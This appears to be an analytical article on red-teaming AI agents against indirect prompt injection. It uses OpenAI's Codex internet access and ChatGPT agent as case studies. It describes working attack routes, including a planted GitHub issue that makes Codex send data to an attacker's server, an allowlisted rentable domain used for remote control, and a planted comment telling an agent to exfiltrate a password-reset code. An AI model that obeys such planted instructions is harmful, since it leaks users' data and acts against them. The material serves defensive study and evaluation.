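# Red-teaming an AI agent before and after it is opened to untrusted input

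## How a red team attacks an agent, and what a new input channel adds

Red-teaming an AI agent means attacking it, with its owner's consent, to find its failures before a hostile party does. The attackers may be people, programs or both. An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it read outside data and take actions over several steps, such as searching the web, opening a file, sending an email or running code. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that every design choice that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more to exploit.

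Much of the added risk comes from what the agent reads. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* points out that early AI systems conversed with a single user, whereas a conversation today may include content from many sources. An input channel is any route by which content enters the model's context, such as the user's message, a web page, an email, a file or a tool's output. Input is untrusted when someone other than the user or the developer can write or alter it. A developer who gives an agent web browsing or mailbox access opens an untrusted channel, and strangers can then put text into the model's context without having an account on the system.

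### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's task. It produces some text and, usually, a tool call. Software outside the model carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next action with that result in view. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the context at step *t* as

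*Hₜ* = (*s*, *u*, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*₁ … *o*ₜ₋₁)

where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's task, the *a*'s are the agent's earlier actions and the *o*'s the tool results. The developer and the user wrote *s* and *u*. The tool results come from outside, and they are where untrusted text gets in.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize unread mail. The agent calls the mail tool, which returns ten messages, one of them from an attacker. The messages enter the same context as the user's request and stay there for the rest of the task. The model receives the request and the messages as one sequence of tokens and has no reliable way to rank instructions by their origin. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in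 which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in untrusted input to make the agent act against the user's wishes. NIST distinguishes the two by what the attacker must be able to do. A direct injection requires sending queries to the model, and an indirect one requires modifying a resource that the model will later read. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", uses it more narrowly, only for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content, and calls a user's attempts to trick the model jailbreaking.

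Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a chat application on OpenAI's models and gave it mock tools: search, a view of the current web page, retrieval of a web address, email, an address book and a simple memory. Every tool returned prepared content, and the agent could not reach any real system. They built it before products such as Bing Chat came out, guessing what those products would look like. When Bing Chat appeared, they tested it too, partly through a browser sidebar that let the model read a page stored on their own machine, so that they did not have to publish an attack.

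The demonstrations were qualitative and did not measure success rates, but they covered a wide range of harm. Planted text led the model to coax personal details out of the user, email the planted text to other people, and save part of it to memory, where it took effect again in a later session. Bing Chat filtered some content when a user typed it but let the same content through when it came from a web page. The results were weaker on GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, where planted comments lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

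The right response also differs between the two forms. A model facing a malicious user can refuse. Under indirect injection, as He and colleagues observe, the user's task is legitimate and the agent often needs the document that carries the attack, so it has to ignore the attack and use the rest. An agent that stopped at any sign of trouble would score perfectly on security but be of little use, so they also measure how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack.

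### A red-team exercise, step by step

A red team first decides what the attacker controls. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind set this up. The attacker cannot change the user's prompt but can alter data that the agent may retrieve, for instance by sending the user an email. The attacker may know roughly what the user tends to ask but does not know the user's private data in advance. While preparing the attack, the attacker sees the model's outputs and, in some cases, the probabilities behind them.

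The red team next chooses a harmful goal and states it precisely enough to check whether the attack achieved it. In the Gemini tests, the goal is exfiltration, which means the model must issue a particular function call that sends the user's private information to the attacker. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), adds goals such as getting the agent to run a program from an unknown address or to send phishing emails to everyone the user is meeting.

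The red team then plants its content in a test environment stocked with fictional private data. In *InjecAgent*, an early public test set, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) put planted text only into fields that an outsider could write, such as the body of a product or doctor review but not the reviewer's name or the star rating. They found that about 30% of their machine-written attack instructions left out some detail that the harmful tool required. They corrected these instructions by hand, because an agent would have failed for lack of information and the failure would have looked like resistance.

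Once the content is in place, a simulated user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as sorting unread mail. A program then checks whether the attack reached its goal. The Gemini check returns 1 if the model's output contains the target function call with the private data in the right format, and 0 otherwise, even if the output talks about the harmful action.

After that the red team revises the attack and tries again. An adaptive attacker changes the attack according to how the target responds, while a static test replays a fixed list. (Some papers also call an attacker adaptive if it knows which defence is in place, and He and colleagues distinguish the two meanings.) Shi and colleagues report that many defences that did well against their fixed set failed when the attack changed slightly. They tune each attack on one set of invented users and secrets, then test it on data not used in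 the tuning to find out whether it works beyond those examples.

Revising attacks can also turn up the same weakness over and over. He et al. compared two automated red-teamers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against one small model. During training, 68.75% of PISmith's attempts succeeded, compared with 33.39% of RL-Hammer's. But the strongest of three unseen attacks still succeeded 47.5% of the time against the model trained on PISmith's discoveries, and 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Both programs tended to reword a few strategies that already worked, so the number of successful attacks was a poor guide to how many separate weaknesses they had found.

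A red team also chooses whether to test the model alone or the finished product. The Gemini tests target the model directly, without the other safeguards in Google's products. (A safeguard is any protection around or inside the model, such as training, a classifier, a permission or a confirmation request.) Such tests can show how the model behaves once planted text reaches it, but they provide little evidence of how often an attack would succeed against the finished product.

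### Counting sources and actions

An attacker needs a place to plant text and a harmful action the agent can take. Security engineers call the study of such combinations source-sink analysis. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies it to ChatGPT, defining a source as a way to influence the system and a sink as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A red team can therefore describe an agent's attack surface as a list of pairs, each joining a source the attacker can write to with a harmful action.

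Suppose an agent reads email and shared documents, and can send email, delete files and make payments. Two sources and three actions give 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of source and action. If the developer also lets it read web pages, that adds a third source, and there are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. If browsing also lets the agent submit web forms, that adds a fourth action, and there are 3 × 4 = 12.

Four of the six pairs that browsing with forms has added start from a web page. The other two start from email and shared documents. Strangers could already write to both, but what they write there can now steer the agent into submitting a form. A red team that planted content only on web pages would miss these two pairs.

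InjecAgent builds its test set by this multiplication. Zhan and colleagues reviewed 330 simulated tools and found 17 that return content an attacker could modify. They wrote 62 harmful instructions, 30 for direct harm such as a payment and 32 for data theft, and paired each instruction with each tool to get 17 × 62 = 1,054 test cases. One more such tool would have added 62 cases.

The number of pairs measures how much an attacker could reach, but not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do, so twelve pairs are not necessarily twice as dangerous as six. Anyone can write a product review, while only a handful of people can edit a shared note, and a payment is harder to trigger if the user has to confirm it. The list is useful mainly as a record of what a test has covered and what a release has made possible.

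### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions, fetch the user's secrets and send them out. Removing any one capability prevents this kind of theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, never reads the attacker's instructions, or cannot send the data out.

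A single tool can supply more than one part. A mail tool gives the agent access to private messages and also delivers text from anyone who knows the address. Willison's fuller example is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, which could read public issues that anyone may file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that leak private material. Web access can also supply two parts, because the agent reads pages that outsiders wrote and its requests to web addresses can carry data out. An agent that previously had only private files may therefore acquire both missing parts in one release.

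Willison recommends that people who combine tools themselves avoid giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, since nobody knows how to prevent these attacks with complete reliability. He notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the outgoing channel. His rule covers only data theft. Untrusted content can lead an agent to delete a file or move money even if the agent can't send data out, so an agent can pass Willison's check and still have dangerous pairs of untrusted inputs and harmful actions.

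### Attack success rate and exposure

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. It means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted as an attempt and as a success. An attempt may be one run of one task, or a series of tries in which only one needs to work. CAISI found that repeating attacks raised the measured rate. Some researchers also exclude runs in which the model produced unusable output. If 50 of 100 runs are unusable and 10 attacks succeed, the rate is 10% over all runs and 20% over valid ones. Zhan and colleagues report both rates.

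The measured success rate also depends on how the runs are judged. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs of an agent system, scored by two judging procedures. The results differed mainly on partial compliance. Under the first procedure, 5.6% of runs were full successes and 2.0% were partial compliance, while under the second the figures were 5.3% and 7.3%. If partial compliance counts as success, the total is 7.6% under the first procedure and 12.6% under the second.

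Exposure is whether the planted content reaches the model during a task. An attack can fail because the model never received the planted text, or because it received the text and did not act on it. An ordinary success rate does not distinguish between the two. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, measured them separately in a small experiment with GPT-4o-mini, an older model. He ran 20 scenarios, each solvable with three tool calls, and varied which tool result carried the planted text. The last column below is calculated from his counts.

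| Tool result with planted text | Attack succeeded | Text reached, attack failed | Text never reached | Success in all 20 runs | Success in exposed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0% |

The overall rate drops from 60% at the first position to 20% at the second, mostly because agents finished the job before they reached the text. Among the runs in which the model saw the text, the rate drops only from 67% to 57%, and with seven such runs at the second position, that difference could easily be chance. The zero at the fifth position comes from a single run in which the model saw the text.

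Since planted text cannot work unread, the quantities are tied together:

success rate = exposure rate × success rate among exposed runs

At the second position, that is 7/20 × 4/7 = 4/20, or 20%. A filter that removes suspicious pages lowers the first factor, exposure, and training the model to disregard planted instructions lowers the second, success among exposed runs.

Published success rates use different denominators, so comparing them directly can mislead. InjecAgent starts each case after the tool has returned the planted text, so it assumes exposure. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) gives success rates only for runs in which an injection surfaced. Those rates range from 24.1% for the model Qwen3-8B to 0.4% for GLM-5.2. The DeepSeek Harness assessment divides by all runs. It separately reports that, under one of its judging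 procedures, planted content reached the model in 21.6% of runs without meeting the criterion for even partial success.

Reducing an agent's exposure to planted content does not by itself prove that fewer attacks succeed. In *SearchInject* (2026), a filter on search results reduced the number of planted pages among the top five results from 104 to 21. But the two small models in that experiment had not verifiably carried out the planted instruction even without the filter, so the experiment could not show a drop in successful attacks, and the paper does not claim one.

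In some tests of current products, no attack succeeded. Willison reports that in an evaluation Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts worked against three recent Claude models in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a public challenge, some 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. These results are much better than any from 2024. If the 720 attempts had been independent, they would rule out a success rate above roughly 0.4% with 95% confidence, but they drew on only 72 scenarios, and the bound holds only for attacks like those tested. Willison likewise cautions that the 6,000 failed attempts by email don't guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would fail.

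### Two comparisons that are easily confused

A red team's "before and after" figures may compare the agent with a new channel closed and open, keeping the safeguards the same. This measures how much risk the channel adds. The figures may instead compare the agent with its safeguards off and on while the channel stays open, which measures how much the safeguards help.

Suppose that attacks through web pages succeed in 40 of 100 runs against an agent without safeguards, and in 5 of 100 with them. The developer can truthfully say that the safeguards stop seven in eight of the attacks that would have succeeded. But for a user whose agent could not read web pages before, the success rate of these attacks has risen from 0 to 5 in 100. Only this second comparison is relevant to deciding whether to turn browsing on.

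The zero in that example was predictable without a test, because nothing planted in a closed channel reaches the model. The exposure rate is 0, so the product is 0 however the model would have responded to the attack. An agent that cannot open web pages passes every web-page attack. That result doesn't show how the model would treat hostile pages, so it is not evidence that the model is robust or that the channel is safe to open.

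A useful test before the channel opens therefore needs a simulated version of it. The public product stays closed while a sandboxed copy of the agent receives a stand-in for the new tool, which returns pages or messages that the red team has written. Greshake and colleagues' mock applications were an early example, and He and colleagues describe the same setup as the place where a developer hardens a model before deployment. In a sandbox, the red team can make sure the planted text reaches the model and measure what happens next. But a sandbox cannot show how often users will encounter planted text once the channel is open, or what kinds of attack strangers will choose to write.

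The comparison should also include runs without an attack, as a control. Rashidi ran his 20 scenarios once with nothing planted, and the agent never took the harmful action, so the successes in his other runs can be attributed to the planted text. Channels that were already open need retesting after the change, because a new action may allow an old email attack to do harm it couldn't do before. Testing with and without the new channel, and with and without the safeguards, gives four conditions, which let a tester separate the risk the channel added from the risk the safeguards removed.

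## OpenAI's Codex: internet access first absent, then optional

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. A user connects it to a repository, which holds a software project's files, and gives it a task such as fixing a bug. Codex reads and edits the files, runs commands and tests, and proposes changes for the user to review. OpenAI released the cloud version as a research preview on May 16, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), each task ran in its own container, an isolated environment on a server, and the agent could not reach outside websites or services while it worked.

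On June 3, eighteen days later, OpenAI let users turn on internet access. It announced no new model with the change, so the case is close to a comparison of the same agent before and after a single channel was opened. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also extended Codex to subscribers on the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan that day.

### Untrusted input in an offline agent

The offline Codex still read text that strangers could write. Its container had a network connection during a setup phase, while it copied the repository and installed dependencies, the packages of other people's code that most software projects rely on. The container lost the connection before the model took control, but it still held the downloaded packages, including their comments and documentation. The repository itself may also hold contributions from people the user has never met.

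Some repository files contained instructions that the model was supposed to follow. Developers can add files named AGENTS.md to explain how to test the code or which style to use. In its published system prompt for codex-1, the version of its o3 model that powered Codex, OpenAI instructed the model to obey any AGENTS.md file that covered a folder in which it changed files, and to run every check that file called for. Direct instructions from the user or developer took precedence in a conflict.

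Codex's system prompt requires the model to follow instructions in AGENTS.md files. This is convenient for a team of programmers, but it means the model can't simply ignore every instruction it finds in the repository. Anyone who manages to alter an AGENTS.md file can add instructions that the model is required to follow. A red team would need to test these files separately from code comments and package documentation, which the model isn't required to obey.

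### What OpenAI assessed in May

OpenAI published its safety assessment of Codex on launch day in the *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025). A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks and safeguards. The addendum covers four risks specific to the product: a user might request something harmful, such as malware; planted instructions might hijack the agent; the agent might make coding mistakes; and it might falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI listed the lack of network access among its safeguards for the first three.

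The card lists three possible harms from prompt injection: leaking the user's code, inserting a harmful change such as a backdoor, and destroying data. Besides cutting off the network, OpenAI restricted the agent to files in the user's configured environment and trained the model to ignore planted instructions. It also gave users a log of the agent's actions and a line-by-line view of its changes.

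To test the training, OpenAI built a set of injection attacks for the Codex environment. The card's examples are attacks meant to make the model abandon its coding task and attacks meant to make it perform a specified action later, such as printing a harmless marker phrase. Codex-1 ignored the attacks 98% of the time.

That is a good score, but it's hard to know what it implies for a determined attacker. The card does not give the number of attacks, break the result down by type, or mention whether the attacks adapted to the model's responses. Neither example involves stealing data or planting a backdoor. A 2% failure rate can also matter a lot if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker with 50 attempts would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an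 illustration.

Without network access, the agent could not load hostile web pages during a task. If an injection reached the model by another route, the container still blocked it from sending data to an outside server or damaging a remote database, regardless of the model's judgment. OpenAI called this "a critical layer of defense". The safety argument for those two harms depended mostly on this restriction, since the 98% result meant that some attacks could still succeed against the model alone.

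The network restriction did much less against harmful code changes. A backdoor can leave the container in proposed changes that the user approves, then do damage once the user runs the code elsewhere. OpenAI relied on the model's training and on the user noticing the problem during review to prevent this.

### What the June setting added

OpenAI left internet access off by default and let users enable it separately for each environment. With access on, the agent could install or upgrade packages during a task and run tests that needed outside resources (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that there were "complex tradeoffs" and urged people to read about the risks (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*).

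OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for the setting, describes two ways to limit the agent's access. The first is an allowlist of domains the agent may contact. Users can write their own list, start from a preset called "Common dependencies", or allow every domain. The second restricts which HTTP methods, or kinds of web request, the agent may use. Users can allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which mostly retrieve information, and block methods such as POST, which normally submit or change it.

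Turning on internet access gives the agent a new source of untrusted text and a way to send private data out. In the source-and-action count, this new action pairs with every older source as well as the new one. Text planted in a dependency could already spoil the agent's work in May, when Codex had no access. With access on, it could also make the agent send the user's code to a stranger.

OpenAI's documentation illustrates this with a routine request, in which a user asks Codex to fix a problem described in a GitHub issue. The issue is public, so a stranger may have written it. It looks like an ordinary bug report but includes a request to run a command. Codex runs the command, which sends information about the project's latest change to a server the stranger controls. The attack uses the internet twice, first to fetch the issue and then to send the stolen data.

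Limiting HTTP methods would block the transfer in this example, which uses a POST request, but a GET request could still carry data out in its URL. An allowlist leaves a similar gap for input, because a trusted site such as GitHub, which is on the preset list, can host text by people the user has no reason to trust.

### No new evaluation with the change

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new safety evaluation when it added internet access. Its June 3 announcement refers readers to a changelog and the documentation, which explains the risks but reports no test results. The May system card has no June addition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for ‘Legitimate Tasks’* (2025) reported that OpenAI had updated its safety evaluations along with the change, but it gave no results, and OpenAI's documents do not support the claim. OpenAI may have run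 tests that it did not publish.

OpenAI later explained its decision in the *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), which accompanied a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on September 15. It had launched Codex without internet access to reduce risks such as prompt injection while it gathered early feedback. Users then told OpenAI that they understood the risks and wanted to choose the level of access themselves. OpenAI gave this demand as its reason for making access optional, and cited no test result that the agent had to reach first.

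That reason has some merit. An agent that cannot install a missing package will fail at many ordinary programming tasks, and a user working on public code may have little to lose. But users can judge how much a leak would harm them far more easily than how likely one is. To judge the likelihood, they needed a measurement taken with the network on, which the May card could not provide.

The September card states that network calls and web search in local environments expand the attack surface, because hostile text can now arrive from websites, documentation and search results. GPT-5-Codex and codex-1 both scored 98% on the card's injection test, but the description of that test repeats the one from May, with the same two examples and no mention of attacks planted on web pages.

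If two successive models get the same near-perfect score on a test, the test may be close to saturated. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports a harder set of tests for disallowed content because its earlier ones had become "relatively saturated". It did not do the same for the injection test, even though injection was the risk that internet access had increased most directly.

### Rehberger's test of the preset allowlist

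On the day of the June release, Willison called the off-by-default approach sensible but warned that any of the 71 domains in the preset allowlist might offer a way to get data out. A week later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported such a domain to OpenAI. He published the finding in August in *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

The domain belonged to a large cloud provider that lets customers run their own servers under its name, so an attacker could rent a server whose address the allowlist accepted. In Rehberger's demonstration, a planted GitHub issue led Codex to download and run a program that connected back to such a server, which gave him remote control of the container, including access to the source code and configuration stored there.

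This single demonstration doesn't measure how often the attack would work. It also required a user to turn on internet access and ask Codex to investigate the issue. But one working example is enough to establish that the allowlist would not contain an attack once the model had complied with it.

The chance of data theft, once the model has read the planted text, is the product of two quantities:

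chance that the model follows the text × chance that the setting then lets the data out

With no network, the second quantity is zero for direct transfers, whatever the model does. Suppose the model follows 2% of attacks. If every approved destination is useless to the attacker, the chance of theft is still 2% × 0 = 0. If the attacker can rent a server on an approved domain, and nothing else stands in the way, it becomes 2% × 1 = 2%. (OpenAI's 98% result doesn't establish the 2% figure for theft, so the number here is only an example.)

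Testing an allowlist mostly means checking whether an outsider can host a program, receive data or read access logs on any of the approved domains. A tester can do much of this without running the agent. Retraining the model will not fix an unsafe domain, and a safe list can become unsafe when a listed website adds a service, even if the model stays the same. The May evaluation could not have caught Rehberger's problem because the allowlist did not exist yet.

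OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as "Not Applicable" on the day he sent it. He does not give the company's reasoning. OpenAI may have regarded the risk as one that users accept when they enable internet access, and Rehberger agrees that the company's warning was clear. But I find it hard to see how a user could anticipate this particular problem from a general warning.

Users who choose a preset over unrestricted access presumably expect it to block servers that anyone can rent. OpenAI's documentation still listed the domain in May 2026. Rehberger advised writing a custom allowlist of only the exact domains a project needs.

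### The defaults in 2026

OpenAI has kept Codex's network access off by default. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (September 2025) described this default for both cloud and local use. The *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* again paired training against prompt injection with sandboxing and configurable network access. By June 2026, *Agent approvals & security* labeled network access "Elevated Risk".

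The cloud version still installs dependencies online before the agent starts work offline. Passwords and other secrets that users provide for the setup phase are removed from the container before the agent starts, so an attacker who succeeds later has less to steal. On a user's own computer, Codex can by default write only to the working folder and temporary directories, and it must ask before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network.

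Web search has a separate setting, which defaults to "cached". In this mode, Codex receives results from an index that OpenAI maintains and does not fetch the live page. An attacker has to get hostile text into the index beforehand and can't change it when the agent searches. The search also sends no request to the attacker's server, which removes one way for data to leave. But a stranger may still have written the indexed text, and OpenAI tells users to treat cached results as untrusted. OpenAI does not quantify how much the cache reduces the risk.

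Users can also turn search off or switch to live results, and live search is the default for anyone who gives Codex full access to their machine. In June 2026 OpenAI added a fourth mode, "indexed", which allows live search queries but lets the agent open only pages whose addresses OpenAI's server has approved. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) places this mode between cached and live.

Approvals protect less when people get tired of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI users who switched to full access, approved commands they did not understand, or wrote rules that allowed far too much. Auto-review, an optional mode, sends requests to leave the sandbox to a second agent instead of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed review. The second agent approved 713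 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of the rejected actions, so the user was interrupted only 3 times.

In a test on synthetic injection cases, the reviewer denied 99.3% of actions that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the missed cases not serious enough to block. These are percentages of the dangerous actions the reviewer was given, so they aren't comparable with the 98% of attacks that codex-1 ignored. Human and automated red teams also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and it doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security.

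OpenAI sets tighter rules for its own staff's use of Codex than it requires of customers. In a May 2026 account of that use, OpenAI (2026) reports that it does not give the agent open-ended outbound access. Administrators allow the destinations they expect Codex to need, block others, and require approval for unfamiliar domains. They also limit search to cached results and prohibit the full-access mode, and employees cannot override these requirements. OpenAI logs the agent's prompts, approvals and network decisions to investigate security alerts and measure how often the network restrictions interrupt work.

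## ChatGPT agent and Lockdown Mode: capabilities held back and switched off again

Codex gained internet access through one separate setting, whereas ChatGPT agent, released on July 17, 2025, combined several channels and actions in one product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as a combination of two earlier products, Operator and deep research. Operator, a research preview from January 2025, carried out tasks on websites by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Deep research read many sources and wrote reports. The new agent also had a terminal for running code, and connectors that let it read the user's data in services such as Gmail and Google Drive.

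OpenAI withheld or restricted some capabilities at launch, and on the same day it published scores for the model's resistance to prompt injection.

### Why joining the tools raised the stakes

Joining two products creates pairs of source and action that neither had alone. Suppose one product has two untrusted sources and one harmful action, and another has one different source and three different harmful actions. The products have 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 pairs when separate and 3 × 4 = 12 when joined. Each of the seven new pairs links a source from one product to an action from the other, so a red team that tested the products separately would have covered none of them.

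ChatGPT agent ran its tools on one virtual computer and kept its context as it moved between them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), it could open a page in a browser, download a file, change it in the terminal and view the result in the browser. Connectors only supplied information. To let the agent act on a site that needed an account, the user took over the browser and logged in, and the agent then continued in that session.

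OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* illustrates the danger with a dinner booking. The user asks the agent to check a calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group. While searching, the agent reads a comment in which a stranger has planted instructions to fetch a password-reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious website. This ordinary task combines all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out).

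OpenAI wrote at launch that its safeguards reduced risk significantly, but that the wider set of tools and users still made the agent's "overall risk profile" higher.

### Four test sets

The system card reports how often the model resisted injection on four sets of test cases. For three of the sets, it also gives scores for Operator with both its original GPT-4o-based model and the o3-based model that replaced it in May 2025.

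| Test set | ChatGPT agent | Operator 4o | Operator o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions, text browser (synthetic cases) | 99.5% | – | – |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser (scenarios from red-teaming) | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Exfiltration of data already in context, visual browser | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Exfiltration of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 67% | 58% | 75% |

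The new model failed in 5% of cases with irrelevant instructions in the visual browser, compared with 11% for Operator o3. But it did worse than Operator o3 on both exfiltration sets. The gap was larger on attacks that require the agent to retrieve private data before sending it out, where the new model failed in 33% of cases and Operator o3 in 25%. This set is also the closest to the dinner example and depends most on what the agent can access.

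OpenAI does not explain the decline or give the number of cases. If each model faced 100 cases, the eight-point gap would have a standard error of roughly six points and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 cases each, the standard error would be about two points and the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. The two-point gap on data already in context is even harder to interpret.

An earlier test found a smaller difference between the same two Operator models. OpenAI (2025) reported in an addendum to its o3 system card that the o3 version was susceptible to 20% of injections, compared with 23% for the 4o version. On the three July sets, the gaps were seven, five and seventeen points. Replacing the model had helped much more against some attacks than others, which a single overall score could not show.

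All four July scores measure the model alone. OpenAI also ran automated monitors and filters, which it could update quickly when it learned of a new attack. In May it had called Operator's injection monitor the primary layer of defense. But the July card gives no detection rate for the injection monitors, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many of the attacks that got past the model would also have got past the finished agent. The 33% failure rate also comes from a test set built to be difficult, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users lost data.

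### What OpenAI withheld at launch

OpenAI launched the agent without ChatGPT's memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI cited the risk that an injection would try to exfiltrate data from memory. Disabling memory put one store of private data out of the agent's reach, even if the model followed instructions injected by a hostile page.

OpenAI also limited the terminal's network access to GET requests for images, certain datasets such as official government statistics, and associated information. As with Codex, allowing only GET requests would not by itself have prevented data theft, so the limit on what the terminal could fetch mattered at least as much. Data could still leave through the browsers, which remained open to the web.

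The third restriction was supervision. When the agent used the visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, "Watch Mode" turned on for the rest of the task and paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit all three measures.

The agent also had to ask for confirmation before certain actions. In OpenAI's tests it asked in 91.0% of the relevant cases, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because of flaws in the test. For the most serious actions, the rate was 100% for changing document permissions and for financial transactions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. The system card reports these results under the agent's own mistakes and describes no attacker in the test. Because the model decides when to ask, a successful injection could also affect that decision, so the figures are weak evidence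 of how often the agent would ask under attack.

ChatGPT agent was also less likely than Operator to refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. It refused 89% of such tasks when users requested them, compared with 92% for Operator 4o and 98% for Operator o3. OpenAI had trained the agent to refuse these tasks, and in May it had listed refusals of high-risk tasks among Operator's defenses against injection.

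The launch restrictions address the same danger as the weak exfiltration scores, but the card does not link any restriction to a particular score or attack. Several security organizations attacked the agent alongside OpenAI's own team, concentrating on ways to exfiltrate data. OpenAI says this work informed its mitigations in general, and it withholds the details to avoid guiding future attackers.

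VentureBeat went further, reporting the day after launch that OpenAI had disabled memory and restricted the terminal because of attacks that red-teamers had demonstrated. Watch Mode came from Operator, but the article described it as a direct response to the red-teamers' findings. The article also attributed three figures from OpenAI's separate work on biological weapons risks to general security testing: 16 researchers with relevant PhDs, 110 submissions, and seven universal attacks found by the UK AI Security Institute.

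The same VentureBeat article compares two different products when it presents the rise from 58% to 67% on fetched data as an improvement made "after red team discoveries". The 58% is the score of Operator's older model, not the same product's score before a repair. The article also leaves out Operator o3. Compared with that model, two of the article's three improvements in injection resistance would have been declines.

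### What became of the restrictions

OpenAI's release notes for the product, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), have only two entries, one for the launch and one for the extension to Enterprise and Edu customers on August 8, 2025. Neither lifts a restriction. OpenAI has since withdrawn the agent. The agent's help page still describes Watch Mode and does not mention the limits on memory or the terminal.

The capabilities came back in other products, each with its own rules. In October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the launch post mostly referred readers with questions about injection to the July system card. The July scores were at best indirect evidence about Atlas, because its agent ran inside the user's own browser, whereas ChatGPT agent had worked on a remote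 computer. In December OpenAI described new automated attacks on Atlas in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

ChatGPT Work, the successor to ChatGPT agent, launched on July 9, 2026, again with some capabilities held back. The launch version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a remote browser that worked only on public pages. It did not accept passwords, sign in to websites or complete payments, and tasks that required any of these stopped. These limits were stricter than those of July 2025, when ChatGPT agent could work on a signed-in site as long as the user watched.

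The stricter stage lasted about seven weeks. On August 25, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus and Pro subscribers became able to have Work complete tasks on some websites that require a login. The user's session could stay signed in for later tasks, and the user could "step away" while the agent continued. The agent stopped for confirmation only at consequential steps such as a reservation or payment. About a year earlier, in July 2025, OpenAI had paused the agent on such sites when the user left.

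OpenAI added safeguards along with the new access. A later version of its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the user types a password into a secure form, which passes it to the remote browser without showing it to the model. A second model first checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing. By default, the agent asks before it visits a new website.

These measures protect the password better than the account. Once the user has signed in, an injection doesn't need the password, because the agent already has the session. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* (2026) singles out the persistent session as the ingredient that made attacks on other AI browsers dangerous. (Those demonstrations, in August, did not include OpenAI's cloud browser.)

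OpenAI says on the revised help page that it tests for prompt injection and that its safeguards "do not eliminate every risk". Neither that page nor the August release note includes a success rate for attacks on signed-in sites or a result that the agent had to reach before OpenAI allowed sign-in.

### Lockdown Mode

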